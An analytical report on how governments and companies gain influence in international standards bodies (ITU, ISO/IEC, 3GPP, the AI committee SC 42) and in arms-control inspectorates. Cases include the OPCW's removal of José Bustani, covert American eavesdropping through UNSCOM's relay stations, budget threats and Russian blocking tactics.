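Technical standards are specifications that let equipment from different makers work together, or that give everyone the same way to test and manage something. Engineers and officials draft them in committees, and a single standard can have hundreds of authors, unlike an IAEA report, which goes out under the director general's name. Governments have started to worry about who chairs these committees. *Competition for Leadership Positions in Standards Development Organizations* (Baron and Kanevskaia, 2021) quotes Christopher Krebs, then head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, telling senators that employees of Huawei and China Mobile held key posts in the bodies writing 5G standards and might steer those bodies towards their own companies.

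Whether a chair could decide the standard depends on who votes. Governments make the final decisions in the study groups of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU). In the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), each country has one vote. In 3GPP, the partnership that writes mobile phone standards, companies vote.

### Governments: the ITU's study groups

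The ITU's standardization sector had 11 study groups in 2024, according to *From 5G to 6G* (2024). An assembly of member governments meets every four years to appoint the groups' chairs and agree on the topics, called Questions, that each group will study.

The process starts when a member government or company submits a proposal. The study group's chair puts it on the agenda and assigns it to the rapporteur for the relevant Question. The rapporteur is an unpaid expert who leads the detailed technical meetings. If the group agrees to start work, an editor maintains the draft and writes up what the meeting has decided. The rapporteur tells the study group when the text is ready.

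Most technical texts then take a fast route. Once the study group consents, the ITU posts the draft for four weeks, and if nobody sends a substantive comment, the draft becomes a standard, which the ITU calls a Recommendation. Texts that touch on policy or regulation take a slower route, in which at least 70% of the governments that reply to a consultation must favour going ahead, and then no government at the meeting may oppose the text.

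A chair therefore can't force through a text that governments have noticed and dislike. But on the fast route, silence counts as approval, which favours those who take part. A chair would gain a lot by getting a sensitive draft treated as routine.

### National bodies: ISO and the IEC

ISO's members are national standards bodies, one per country. Germany's DIN and the American ANSI are private organizations, while China's SAC is part of the state market regulator.

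Work on a new ISO standard begins if two thirds of the committee's participating members that vote approve it and four or five of those members promise to supply experts. A working group then writes the text. Its leader, the convenor, runs the discussion, and a project leader or editor manages the draft. When the convenor thinks the text is ready, it goes to the whole committee for comment, and the committee's chair judges whether the members have reached consensus.

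After that, the vote opens to more national bodies. According to ISO (2026), both the draft standard and the final draft need approval from at least 75% of the national bodies that cast a vote. *Gouverner la standardisation par les changements d'arene* (2009), a French study of how computing standards bodies govern themselves, points out that bodies that took no part in the drafting can vote too. A chair who has worn down the objectors in a committee of 15 countries may therefore face them again when the full membership votes.

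The committee secretariat is separate from the chair and arguably a better post to hold. The national body that holds it supplies a manager who circulates drafts, runs ballots, compiles comments and keeps the minutes. The secretariat also nominates the committee's chair. ISO's Technical Management Board makes the appointment and decides which country gets each committee secretariat. The board had 15 members in 2025, including one from China and one from the United States, according to *第93回 ISO/TMB（技術管理評議会）結果報告* (Saruhashi, 2025), a report by the Japanese member. Because the secretariat nominates the chair, a country that holds the secretariat can keep the chair for a long time. In January 2026 the board appointed Pan Wei, China's nominee, to chair ISO/TC 154, the committee on commercial documents and data (ISO/TC 154, 2026). She succeeded Shi Yu, also from China, who had chaired the committee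 since 2021.

Some rules limit a chair's influence. ISO chairs may serve no more than nine years, although *TMB Resolutions 2025*, a record of decisions by ISO's Technical Management Board from the Japanese Standards Association, includes a one-year exception for the committee on sustainable cities. Members can also appeal. The board's 2026 papers, from the same association, list appeals by the Australian and Canadian standards bodies against a proposed new standard in the risk-management committee.

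### Companies: 3GPP

Seven regional standards organisations run 3GPP: two from Japan and one each from North America, Europe, China, South Korea and India. They set its general policy and publish its standards. More than 850 member companies and organisations make the technical proposals, according to *6G* (2024). *Channel Coding Toward 6G* (2024) calls the work "contribution-driven", which means in practice that nothing gets into a specification unless a company writes it up and defends it.

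*Networking for the Metaverse* (2023) describes how one working group sets requirements, others design the architecture, and others write the detailed protocols. Each stage begins with a study and ends with binding text. A rapporteur, often from the company that proposed the work, maintains the document. The chair decides which of a meeting's many proposals the full group will discuss and which go to smaller side sessions, then declares what the group has agreed. Support staff at ETSI, the European partner, number the documents and prepare the official versions.

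Members elect each working group's chair every two years. If more than one candidate stands, the winner needs 71% of the votes in a secret ballot. If nobody reaches that, the leading candidates go to a second ballot. A chair needs a letter of support from an employer, and a chair who moves to another company needs the group's consent to stay on. The chair and vice-chair can't come from the same region or corporate group unless nobody else is available. Chairs must act impartially. Members can take an objection to a higher committee, and the group can dismiss a chair by secret vote.

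In mobile telephony, governments get involved at the end, through the ITU, which mostly approves what companies have already written. Its radio sector adopted 3GPP's specifications as the global standards for 3G, 4G and 5G.

### What a chair can do without a vote

A chair can shape the agenda, the order of speakers and the running of meetings. ITIF, a Washington technology think tank, grants this in *America's National Security Concerns Over China Shouldn't Imperil Its Leadership* (2023), although it argues that holding such posts doesn't amount to power. Baron and Kanevskaia say chairs have more power than this, because they decide whether to accept a technical contribution, whether the group has reached consensus and whether to hold a vote, and they can cause long delays.

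One of the clearest recorded abuses of a standards committee involved two American companies and no foreign government. In 1971 McDonnell & Miller, which made safety devices for boilers, wanted to stop a smaller rival, Hydrolevel. A McDonnell & Miller executive was vice-chair of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers subcommittee that interpreted the Society's boiler code. He and the subcommittee's chair helped draft a question to the Society about the kind of device Hydrolevel sold. The chair then drafted the reply, which went out on the Society's letterhead, and McDonnell & Miller's salesmen used it to tell customers that Hydrolevel's product broke the code. In 1982 the Supreme Court held the Society liable under antitrust law.

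The committee hadn't voted on that reply. The chair's power lay in interpreting an existing standard, which is easy to miss if one looks only at how standards are adopted. Later accusations have been harder to prove. TruePosition, an American company, sued, claiming that its competitors had misused their positions in 3GPP to keep its phone-location technology out of a standard. The governing bodies of 3GPP and ETSI found that the chair's decisions in that dispute had not broken their procedures.

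Baron and Kanevskaia studied how vacant chairs in existing working groups were filled at 3GPP and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an open group that writes internet protocols. They used 310,685 attendance records to compare the people who had been attending, including their experience and employers. Experience and expertise mattered most at both organisations. Working for a leading company also improved a person's chances at the IETF, where people take part as individuals, but the effect was not significant at 3GPP, where they openly represent companies. Baron and Kanevskaia suggest that 3GPP's explicit balancing of interests may be the reason.

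This is only partly reassuring, because the data end in early 2019 and cover who became chair, not what chairs did afterwards. Qualcomm and Intel, both major participants in these bodies, were among the sponsors of the research centre. Companies can also hire people with the experience that wins chairs. Huawei and other Chinese firms began by recruiting experienced Western participants to represent them, according to research summarised by the United States Studies Centre at the University of Sydney.

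### Who holds the posts

ISO publishes the number of committee secretariats and working-group convenors that each national body supplies. Its 2023 figures for the six leading countries were:

| | Committee secretariats | Convenors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 93 | 416 | 509 |
| Germany | 133 | 367 | 500 |
| China | 81 | 292 | 373 |
| Japan | 81 | 228 | 309 |
| United Kingdom | 75 | 229 | 304 |
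| France | 82 | 220 | 302 |

China's total was 21 in 1998, according to the United States Studies Centre. Its recent gains have mostly been in convenors. By ISO's count, China went from 199 convenors in 2019 to 292 in 2023, while its committee secretariats went from 79 to 81 after a dip to 66 in 2020. Japan's numbers barely moved. Convenors lead the groups that draft the text, but they have no say over ballots or the choice of the committee's chair.

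More recent figures point the same way but are harder to compare. GMT8 Press' *During the "Fourteenth Five-Year Plan" period, China took the lead* (2025) reports that China's regulator claimed 26 new committee secretariats, 30 new chairs and 486 new convenors for 2021–2025. These figures count posts gained but not any lost. DIN's *Deutschland bleibt weltweit führend beim Engagement in der internationalen Normung* reports that Germany ranks first with 17.1% of ISO's committee secretariats and that China has doubled its share. At the IEC, China had 15 committee secretariats in 2024, up from six in 2012, but Germany had 38 and the United States 27.

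The Chinese state takes a close interest in who applies for these posts. In April 2026 the regulator published 11 applications that it had provisionally approved, including three rival Chinese bids for the secretariat of an IEC avionics committee, according to *SAMR Announces Preliminary Approvals for Chinese Institutions Seeking Key IEC Roles* (2026) from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy. Other governments are also becoming more deliberate about these posts. A draft of Japan's 2026 intellectual-property plan includes a target of staying among the top five holders of ISO and IEC committee secretariats in 2030. In Germany, DIN's *KU Jahresbericht 2025* proposes working out with the federal government how to pay for secretariats, since the national body that takes one on has to fund it.

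China has also done well by helping to set up new committees. According to *China hosts ISO committee, advances global TCM standards* (Wang, 2026), the committee on traditional medicine, whose secretariat is in China, has released 135 standards for traditional Chinese medicine and is working on 66 more. A Chinese expert also chairs the subcommittee on brain-computer interfaces, a field with few established players. Leading a new committee is probably easier than taking over an old one from DIN.

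China does not yet hold a majority of posts anywhere. Members of the OECD, a club of mostly rich democracies, held 84% of ISO's leadership posts in 2023 and more than 90% of the IEC's committee secretariats throughout the past decade. The United States Studies Centre compared posts with patents and scientific papers, and found European countries over-represented and China under-represented. The centre acknowledges that Chinese patent subsidies may exaggerate China's under-representation by inflating its patent count.

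National counts also don't show who employs the people counted. An American company with engineers in London, Frankfurt and Singapore can have staff on the British, German and Singaporean delegations at once.

### Huawei's polar codes

Radio signals pick up errors on the way, so phones and base stations add extra bits that let the receiver correct them. In 2016 the 3GPP working group on the radio layer had to choose an error-correction method for 5G. Huawei backed polar codes, which the Turkish engineer Erdal Arıkan had introduced less than a decade earlier. Qualcomm, Samsung and others backed low-density parity-check (LDPC) codes, which date from the early 1960s. A company whose engineers had spent years on the winning method could expect a head start and patent royalties.

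The group chose LDPC codes for large blocks of user data at its October meeting in Lisbon. In November, in Reno, it extended LDPC to the rest of the data channel. It also chose polar codes for the control channel, which carries the short messages that tell a phone when to send and listen, so every 5G phone contains both kinds of code.

The chair at the time, Satoshi Nagata, worked for the Japanese operator NTT Docomo, so neither the American nor the Chinese camp held the post. Nagata could influence how the group framed the question and how long it argued, but technical votes at 3GPP, like its elections, need 71%, so a determined minority can block either side. A split was a natural compromise. Huawei got its share because it had done the research and lined up support from other companies.

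Chinese companies did not always vote as a bloc, either. Lenovo preferred LDPC for the data channel in Lisbon. When this became widely known in China in 2018, internet users called the company unpatriotic, and its founder, Liu Chuanzhi, published a letter defending it. After that, a Chinese engineer would think harder about voting against Huawei. In 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that organisers had told Chinese participants in two telecoms standards meetings to vote for Huawei's proposal, which would break the rules of such bodies.

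### "New IP" at the ITU

In September 2019 Huawei, two Chinese state-owned operators and the Chinese industry ministry asked the ITU to start work on New IP, a successor to the internet's basic protocols. They argued that today's internet couldn't support holograms or remote surgery because it doesn't guarantee when data will arrive. Critics replied that engineers could extend the existing protocols, and that the design would give network operators, which in China belong to the state, more power to identify users and cut them off.

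On paper, the timing was good for Huawei. Houlin Zhao was secretary-general of the ITU, and critics already accused him of favouring Chinese industry. 9DASHLINE's *How China became the standard maker* calls the ITU under Zhao one of the key sites of the contest between China and the United States. Huawei also had a more useful post lower down. Since 2018, Richard Li of Futurewei, its American research arm, had chaired an ITU focus group on the networks of 2030, which argued that current protocols would not be enough.

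The chair of a focus group can produce reports but not standards. To get a standard, the backers needed a study group to open a work item, and American and European governments opposed them there. The IETF, which maintains the existing protocols, told the ITU that it saw no need for a replacement. By the end of 2020 the study groups had declined to take up the proposal, though parts of it came back later under other names.

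Zhao could not have rescued the idea, because the standardization bureau had its own elected director, Chaesub Lee of South Korea, and neither man had a vote in a study group. Li's position as chair did get the idea a hearing, but it also gave opponents time to organise. Press coverage in 2020 then gave governments that seldom send anyone to study groups a reason to pay attention.

### Facial recognition, where few objected

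Surveillance standards fared better at the ITU. Press reports in late 2019 described draft standards on facial recognition and video monitoring from ZTE, the camera maker Dahua and China Telecom. The proposed uses included police checks on people in public places and monitoring of employees' attendance. From 2017, Noah Luo of Huawei chaired the multimedia study group, which handled much of the ITU's work on video surveillance.

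The Chinese drafts faced little competition, so their adoption doesn't show that the chair decided the outcome. Chinese companies' share of annual contributions to the ITU's telecommunication standards rose from 4% in 2002 to 55% by 2021, according to a study that the United States Studies Centre cites. Many Western companies had stopped attending, and human rights groups are rarely represented. When most participants work for the companies that wrote a draft, it can pass on the fast route whoever holds the chair.

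This probably doesn't count as capture under the narrow definition, because the companies used the ITU's procedures and other members could have objected. The companies gained influence by attending, and the remedy would be for others to attend too.

It is less clear what the standards changed. A Recommendation is not binding, but some governments in Africa, the Middle East and Asia write ITU texts into national policy because they lack the engineers to develop their own. Chinese companies already sell cameras in many of those countries, so a sale after a standard's adoption is weak evidence that the standard led to it. Evidence is thin even for the broader worry that China uses standards to lock in Belt and Road countries. *What Washington Gets Wrong About China and Technical Standards* (Sheehan and Feldgoise, Carnegie Endowment, 2023) found few documented cases, mostly involving railways.

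### Is China taking over?

Alarm about Chinese influence in standards bodies is partly about China's intentions. The Diplomat's *Is China Stacking the Technology Deck by Setting International Standards* (2021) describes a state-directed push for influence in these bodies as part of Xi Jinping's plan to make China a "cyber great power". War on the Rocks' *The Measure of a Country* warned of China Standards 2035, a research project that it expected to become an aggressive national strategy. Pollock and Taylor, in *Understanding China's Engagement in Technical Standards Bodies*, argue that China is seeking dominance by taking up leadership posts, and that its skilful use of procedure caught democracies unprepared.

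Sheehan and Feldgoise think this misreads how standards work. China Standards 2035 set off infighting in the Chinese bureaucracy, and the government never fully adopted its recommendations. More importantly, anyone who wants to push a bad standard has to get it past a committee that works by consensus and then get companies to use it. Most international standards are voluntary, so companies can ignore a bad one, as they have ignored many ITU standards.

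Sheehan and Feldgoise also looked for evidence of manipulation. They read replies from 15 American organisations, mostly trade associations, to a request by NIST, the US standards agency, for information about Chinese conduct. One described a case of undue influence, and two others said the problem existed but gave no example. American standards professionals told Sheehan and Feldgoise privately that such incidents were exceptions. *Will China Set Global Tech Standards*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, similarly treats China's coordinated effort on 5G as far from typical.

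Fifteen letters are a small sample, and their writers may have kept quiet for fear of retaliation in China or a heavy-handed response in Washington. Sheehan and Feldgoise acknowledge this and call their conclusion tentative. Their evidence does undermine the habit of treating a count of posts or proposals as a measure of power. ITIF's *Unpacking the Biden Administration's Strategy for Technical Standards* (2023) criticizes American security officials for misusing such a count. China also pays companies for each proposal they submit, so a large number of proposals may reflect the subsidy more than influence. *2025年我国标准国际化工作成效显著* (Li, 2026) reports 505 Chinese proposals to ISO and the IEC in 2025, nearly 16% more than the year before.

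Voluntary adoption protects best where a standard stands alone, though. A phone maker can ignore an ITU text on cameras, but it can't leave polar codes out of a 5G phone, because the phone wouldn't connect. In mobile telephony, the protection has to come from the first hurdle, which is high at 3GPP.

Firms also lose the freedom to ignore a bad standard when a government makes it compulsory. World Trade Organization rules tell countries to base their product requirements on international standards where these exist. Sheehan and Feldgoise point out that China can exploit this by getting a domestic standard through the ITU and then requiring it at home as the "international" one, which disadvantages foreign firms. This works even if other countries don't adopt the standard. A body that set binding safety thresholds for AI workloads would have the same weakness, because nobody subject to them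 could ignore a bad one.

### The committee on artificial intelligence

ISO and the IEC's joint committee on information technology, JTC 1, has a subcommittee on AI called SC 42. *Standardisation meets global competition*, by the German workplace safety body KAN, calls SC 42 the key international committee for AI standards and argues that positions taken early in such fields are decisive.

The United States has held the committee secretariat, through ANSI, since ISO and the IEC created SC 42 in 2017. The first chair, Wael William Diab, was also an American nominee, but he worked for Huawei when the committee first met, in Beijing in 2018. A count by country would therefore assign the chair to the United States, while Krebs's employer-based test would assign it to China. ISO limits chairs to nine years, so his term has to end around now. ISO has appointed another American nominee, Laura Lindsay,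 to chair the parent committee, JTC 1, from 2027 to 2029, according to JSA's *Resolutions Adopted by the Technical Management Board in 2026* (2026).

By 2024 SC 42 had published 31 standards and was developing 35 more, according to *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024). Some define terms, while the best known, ISO/IEC 42001, sets out how an organisation should manage its use of AI. It requires policies, assigned responsibilities, risk assessments and records, among other things, and companies can pay an auditor to certify that they comply.

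A chair has little chance to favor one country through standards like these. They don't cap what a model may do or how much computing power may go into it, so no country loses much if the wording favors another. The 2024 paper instead argues that the process is too slow for AI and that most of the committee's members lack deep expertise in it. It also found that the government institutes that test advanced AI models had played little part.

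### Europe's remedy for company influence

The European Union has focused on voting rules rather than on who holds the chair. The European Commission asks one of three organisations to write a standard, and a product that meets the standard may be presumed to comply with EU law. Two of the organisations, CEN and CENELEC, are made up of national standards bodies. In the third, ETSI, companies are members and vote directly, and large companies have more votes than small ones. Non-European multinationals, including Huawei, could therefore help decide standards that support European law.

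The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2480* (2022), which has applied since 9 July 2023, lets only national standards bodies decide whether to accept a Commission request for a standard, whether to open the new work items it needs, and whether to adopt, revise or withdraw the standard. National bodies from outside the European Economic Area may still take part, but they shouldn't be able to block a decision that the others support. The Commission may send requests only to organisations that follow this rule.

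The change made little difference to who decides at CEN and CENELEC, whose technical boards agreed unanimously on how to apply it (CEN-CENELEC, 2023). ETSI, however, had to take votes away from its own members. Bauer, Erixon and colleagues (2023), economists at a free-trade think tank in Brussels, wrote that the process has worked because companies run it, and that by trying to control it the EU "risks killing the goose that lays the golden egg".

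Their fear may be overdone, because the law covers only requested standards, and companies still do the drafting and can hold the chairs and rapporteurs' posts. But these gaps also limit what the law can achieve. A company that writes the only serious draft has already made most of the choices by the time the national bodies vote. Multinationals also take part in those bodies, often in several countries, so they can use the German or French body, for example, to regain some of the influence that the EU took away at ETSI.

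## How have powerful states steered inspectorates without winning the top post?

An inspectorate checks whether states are keeping their promises to disarm. Governments that cannot put one of their own nationals in charge of one have other ways to influence it, like the multinationals at ETSI. They can remove a head they dislike, lend the body staff who also serve someone else, threaten its budget, or stall the meetings where governments direct its work. Between them, the United States and Russia have tried all four. A state under inspection can also refuse individual inspectors, as Iran has done.

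### Removing the head: José Bustani

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, inspects chemical plants and oversees the destruction of stockpiles under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Its first director-general, the Brazilian diplomat José Bustani, took office in 1997. In May 2000 the Conference, the meeting of all member states, reappointed him by acclamation, a year early, for a term due to end in May 2005. The United States supported him, and Secretary of State Colin Powell praised his leadership in a 2001 letter.

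By late January 2002, Washington wanted José Bustani, the head of the chemical weapons inspectorate, to leave. It first worked quietly with Germany, Japan, Poland and South Korea to get Brazil to arrange his departure, according to Brugger (2002), *Chemical Weapons Convention Chief Removed at U.S. Initiative*. Then John Bolton, an under secretary of state, went to see him. Bustani remembered being given 24 hours to resign, while Bolton recalled offering "a gracious and dignified exit", according to the Star-Advertiser's *To ousted boss, arms watchdog was seen as an obstacle in Iraq*.

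Bustani refused, so in March the United States asked the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council to call for his resignation. The motion got 17 votes, with 5 against and 18 abstentions. It failed because the Council needs two thirds of all its members, or 28 votes, to decide a matter of substance, so abstentions had the same effect as votes against.

The United States then called a special session of the Conference, which appoints the director-general and counts votes differently. A motion there needs two thirds of the yes and no votes, so abstentions don't count. On 22 April the Conference dismissed Bustani by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions, as the OPCW's *Report of the First Special Session* (2002) records. Only a third of the 145 members voted to remove him. If 18 of the abstainers had voted no, the motion would have failed. France and most of the Latin American states present abstained,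 though Brazil, Cuba and Mexico voted against the motion.

The official case against Bustani concerned his management. In the Acronym Institute's *Statements to CWC Special Session, April 21*, the American representative, Donald Mahley, accused him of poor financial control, arbitrary personnel decisions and disdain for the Council. The OPCW was in trouble, and the State Department said the organisation would carry out only 55% of the inspections planned for that year. Bustani blamed "chronic underfunding" and said the external auditor had given his 2001 accounts a clean report. Mahley conceded that Bustani had not caused all the financial difficulties.

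The alleged reason for Bustani's removal was his effort to bring Iraq into the convention, which would have sent OPCW inspectors there while the Bush administration was claiming that Iraq had chemical weapons. Avis Bohlen, who had been Bolton's deputy, told the Associated Press that this initiative "made Bolton decide he had to go", according to a 2005 report in the Sun Journal. Bolton has ridiculed this explanation and said Bustani came up with it only after the invasion.

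He is partly right. In the OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General at the Special Session* (2002), delivered eleven months before the war, Bustani complained that his critics blamed him for seeking Iraq's membership, but he did not accuse them of clearing the way for an invasion. Iraq was already part of the dispute, though, because a State Department paper had objected to an "inappropriate role" for the OPCW there. Bohlen's account is especially credible because she had worked for Bolton and thought Bustani had overstepped in some matters.

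Bustani also described more ordinary pressure, saying that Bolton had asked him to overlook some results of inspections in the United States and to hire certain Americans, and that he had refused. In his speech, Mahley quoted a private document of 5 April in which Bustani offered to replace his Australian deputy with an American "freely chosen by the United States" if Washington called off the special session. On the same day, Bustani had written to foreign ministers that he would give the largest contributors no special treatment. If Mahley quoted the document fairly, Bustani was willing to give the United States a senior post to keep his own job.

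Bustani took his dismissal to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization (ILO), which hears employment disputes for many international bodies. The OPCW argued that a director-general was not a staff member and that his removal was a political decision the judges could not review. The tribunal rejected both arguments in *Judgment No. 2232*, delivered in July 2003. It reasoned that a fixed term protects an executive head's independence, and that officials would be "vulnerable to pressures and to political change" if governments could end the term whenever they liked. It accepted that members could dismiss a head for grave misconduct, but only after an independent and impartial body had heard the defence. The Conference had offered Bustani no such hearing, and the tribunal found its stated reasons "extremely vague".

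Mahley had set out the opposite principle the day after the vote. In *Statement by Ambassador Donald A. Mahley* (2002), he compared the Conference to a company's shareholders and said the director-general "serves at their pleasure". The analogy fits the OPCW's duty to follow its members' instructions, but it fits an inspectorate less well when its members are also the states it inspects.

The tribunal annulled the dismissal and awarded Bustani his remaining salary, 50,000 euros for moral injury (he had asked for a million) and 5,000 euros in costs. He had not asked for his job back, and Rogelio Pfirter of Argentina had held it for a year. The judges did not rule on Iraq or on Bustani's claim that the United States had misused its financial power, because the missing safeguards were enough to decide the case. The OPCW paid the damages from its own budget, so the United States covered about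 a fifth of them.

It is unclear how much the United States gained by having José Bustani removed as head of the OPCW in April 2002. UN and IAEA inspectors still entered Iraq that November, and their findings did not prevent the war. An OPCW visit early that year might have made the case for invasion harder to build, but Iraq did not join the Chemical Weapons Convention until 2009. The effect of the removal on the heads of other agencies is impossible to measure. The United States kept to the rules with IAEA head Mohamed ElBaradei in 2005 and only opposed his reappointment.

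### Lending staff: UNSCOM in Iraq

The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) shows what a state can get from an inspectorate whose head it does not control. The Security Council created it after the 1991 Gulf War to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. Its executive chairmen were Rolf Ekeus, a Swede, and from 1997 Richard Butler, an Australian.

UNSCOM had no staff of its own, so governments seconded and paid almost everyone at its headquarters and on its inspection teams, according to *Observations and Lessons Learned*, a history by its successor, UNMOVIC. Its American deputy head, Charles Duelfer, was seconded from the State Department. The arrangement caused trouble almost at once. In 1991, American team leaders sent their findings straight to Washington until Ekeus stopped them.

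In the worst breach, American intelligence used UNSCOM's video relay stations to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. From 1993 UNSCOM installed cameras at Iraqi factories and research sites, eventually covering more than 300 sites, and inspectors drove out to collect the tapes. In March 1996, with Iraq's consent, it began sending the pictures to Baghdad by radio through a chain of relay stations. The technicians who built and maintained the relays were American intelligence operatives, as Gellman (1999) reported in the Washington Post. They hid antennas in some of the stations to intercept microwave links between Iraqi commanders and their troops.

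This traffic had little to do with banned weapons. One inspector told Gellman that UNSCOM had no interest in the rotation of Iraqi army units. According to Gellman's sources, neither Ekeus nor Butler knew about the antennas, although the CIA told Duelfer so that headquarters would not interfere. American officials judged it worth the risk of discrediting international arms control, because the information was valuable and discovery seemed unlikely.

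The evidence came from unnamed officials and classified documents. Ekeus doubted it because, he said, Iraqi technicians took the relay stations apart all the time and would have found anything that did not belong. But the CIA, the Pentagon, the White House and the State Department all declined to repeat their earlier denials.

UNSCOM's leaders did know about a separate operation, which used commercial scanners to intercept short-range radio messages from Iraqis hiding weapons material. The United States gave UNSCOM the intercepts relevant to disarmament and kept the rest, according to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*. The same Iraqi security services guarded both the weapons and Saddam Hussein, so the remaining intercepts were useful for other purposes, reportedly including choosing targets for the American and British air strikes of December 1998.

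Accusations of American interference had circulated since the summer of 1998, and this operation became public on 6 January 1999. Butler denied that his team were spies. *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* (Lippman and Goshko, 1999) reports that Clinton administration officials acknowledged receiving information but called it a byproduct of the inspectors' work. Kofi Annan, the UN secretary-general, could do little because UNSCOM answered to the Security Council, not to him. In February Butler announced that he would not seek another term, and the story of the hidden antennas came out in March.

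Iraq had banned inspections in August 1998, and the inspectors left just before the December strikes, so the disclosures did not end the inspections. They did make it very hard for UNSCOM to return, because Iraq had long called it a cover for espionage and turned out to be partly right. The United States used the inspectors' access to spy, but this falls outside the narrow definition of capture because nobody has shown that the antennas changed a finding.

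In March 1999 a panel under the Brazilian diplomat Celso Amorim recommended a new body, and the Security Council set one up that December. The UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC) differed from its predecessor in several ways:

- The UN employed the staff itself, on long contracts at headquarters and short ones for inspectors, whom it called up from a roster.
- A small share of Iraq's oil revenue paid for the work, according to UNMOVIC's *Basic facts*, so the commission did not depend on donors.
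- Governments could still supply intelligence, but the panel wanted the relationship to be "one-way only", so that nothing went back.
- Staff who planned inspections worked in a different division from those who analysed the results, and a separate unit handled outside information.

Governments still tried to influence the inspectorate despite these rules. The Washington Institute described UNMOVIC's first head, Hans Blix of Sweden, as resisting pressure from Security Council members over hiring. The rules also did not end the inspectorate's dependence on powerful states. UNMOVIC said a UN inspection agency needs complete independence, but also needs the Council's permanent members to be united and to support it. Those members have the best satellites and the most weapons specialists, so an inspectorate that shuts them out will probably see less. The IAEA has the same problem on a smaller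 scale with its cost-free experts.

The Americans later lost access to Iraq because of the antennas, though they might have lost it anyway. Inspectors stayed out until November 2002. UNMOVIC concluded that Iraq did banned missile work only between 1999 and 2002, while no inspectors were there.

### Withholding money, or leaving

Financial pressure helped to remove Bustani. The United States paid 22% of the OPCW's budget and, according to an official there, implicitly threatened not to pay the rest of its dues if he stayed. Diplomats later recalled warnings that Japan and others would also withhold money. Bustani put the sum at stake at 6 million euros, half of that year's American contribution, or perhaps 10 to 12 million if other governments did the same. He asked delegates whether the OPCW's independence was "this cheap". Nobody can say how many of the 48 votes to remove him resulted from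 the threat, because many of the governments that cast them were American allies and some shared the complaints about him.

The rules on unpaid dues gave members little protection. Fifteen states at the special session could not vote because they were too far behind on their payments. The United States also owed the OPCW money, but not enough to lose its vote. Such rules penalize poor members that fall years behind, but a large contributor can do far more damage by paying a few months late, without losing its vote. The UN has the same loophole, since a state loses its General Assembly vote only when it owes two years' dues. By early 2026 the United States owed the UN's regular budget more than $2 billion, most of the total that members had failed to pay.

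Walking out has worked as a threat when the demand was narrow. In September 1982 the IAEA's General Conference rejected the credentials of Israel's delegation, the year after Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor. The United States left the meeting and suspended its participation in the agency. It returned a few months later, after the agency confirmed that Israel remained a full member. The other members knew what would bring the United States back and could easily do it.

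The American departures of 2026 were different because they came with no terms for returning. On 7 January Donald Trump ordered the government to leave 66 international organisations, 31 of them in the UN system. The 66 included the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate science, and the International Renewable Energy Agency. The United States was already leaving the World Health Organization and UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, described the 66 as redundant, badly run or serving other people's agendas.

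The order spared the ITU, the IAEA, the OPCW and the International Civil Aviation Organization. American officials said they wanted to fund standard-setting bodies where the United States competes with China, and they named the ITU, the International Maritime Organization and the ILO. That explanation fits the ITU, where Bogdan-Martin was seeking a second term, better than it fits the IAEA and the OPCW, which do not mainly set standards. A likelier reason for sparing those two is that Washington relies on their inspectors to see inside countries that would not admit Americans, though this is an inference.

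The 66 entries on the list include the UN Department of Economic and Social Affairs, which Chinese nationals have long led. Its inclusion fits badly with the aim of competing with China. The order could mean only that Washington would stop taking part in the department and, where the law allowed, stop funding it. Judging by what happened at the UN's industrial development agency after the Americans left, this will hardly reduce China's influence over the department.

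Other members have mostly responded by raising money. In 2025, for instance, the World Health Organization's members agreed to raise their compulsory dues by 20%. Replacing the lost money keeps an agency running and also ends the departing state's leverage over it, since a government can threaten to stop paying only while others still expect it to pay.

### Blocking: who may say who used chemical weapons

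Russia quarrelled with the OPCW over the inspectors' mandate. During the Syrian civil war, OPCW investigators could report whether chemical weapons had been used but not who had used them. In 2015 the Security Council created a joint UN–OPCW team to name those responsible. The team blamed the Syrian government, Russia's ally, for several attacks. In late 2017 Russia vetoed attempts to renew the team's mandate, and the team closed.

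Britain and its partners moved the question of who was behind chemical attacks to the OPCW Conference, where no state has a veto. They called a special session and proposed that the organisation's secretariat identify the attackers. The proposal needed two thirds of those voting and passed in June 2018 by 82 votes to 24, with Russia, Syria and Iran opposed, according to Al-Bab's *Ban on chemical weapons is reinforced by today's crucial vote* (2018).

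Russia argued that only the Security Council could assign blame and that the Conference had in effect rewritten the treaty. The other side could point to the Conference's broad power to examine any matter within the convention's scope. The ILO tribunal had accepted that reading of the same article in Bustani's case, although it ruled for him. Russia's objection had some basis, since a finding of guilt can lead to sanctions or air strikes and the drafters had not explicitly given inspectors the power to make one. But leaving the question to the Security Council would have let Russia protect Syria indefinitely.

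After losing the vote, Russia tried to stop the work by other means. In November 2018 it opposed the budget that paid for the new investigators, but the budget passed by 99 votes to 27. The investigators' first report, in 2020, held the Syrian air force responsible for three attacks. That October Russia invited Bustani to address the Security Council and question the OPCW's handling of an attack on the Syrian town of Douma, but Western members blocked him from speaking. In April 2021 the Conference suspended Syria's right to vote and to hold office. The Trench's *Sanctioning Syria* analyses that decision.

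Russia had more success in delaying matters that concerned itself. After the opposition leader Alexei Navalny was poisoned in 2020, Britain and 44 other states put four formal questions to Russia through the Executive Council and found the replies unsatisfactory. Russia sent its own questions to Britain, France, Germany and Sweden and said it was also unsatisfied, according to The Trench's *OPCW*. The exchange could go on indefinitely without a finding. Any 14 of the Council's 41 members can block a decision by voting no, abstaining or staying away.

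In November 2023 Russia lost its Council seat for the first time since the OPCW began work, when Lithuania, Poland and Ukraine won the seats open to Eastern Europe. The practical loss was modest. Russia kept its vote in the Conference and had never had a veto in the Council, though any blocking minority there, which needs 14 members, lost a reliable one. The defeat matters more as a sign that, as at the ITU, few governments would support Russia in a secret ballot.

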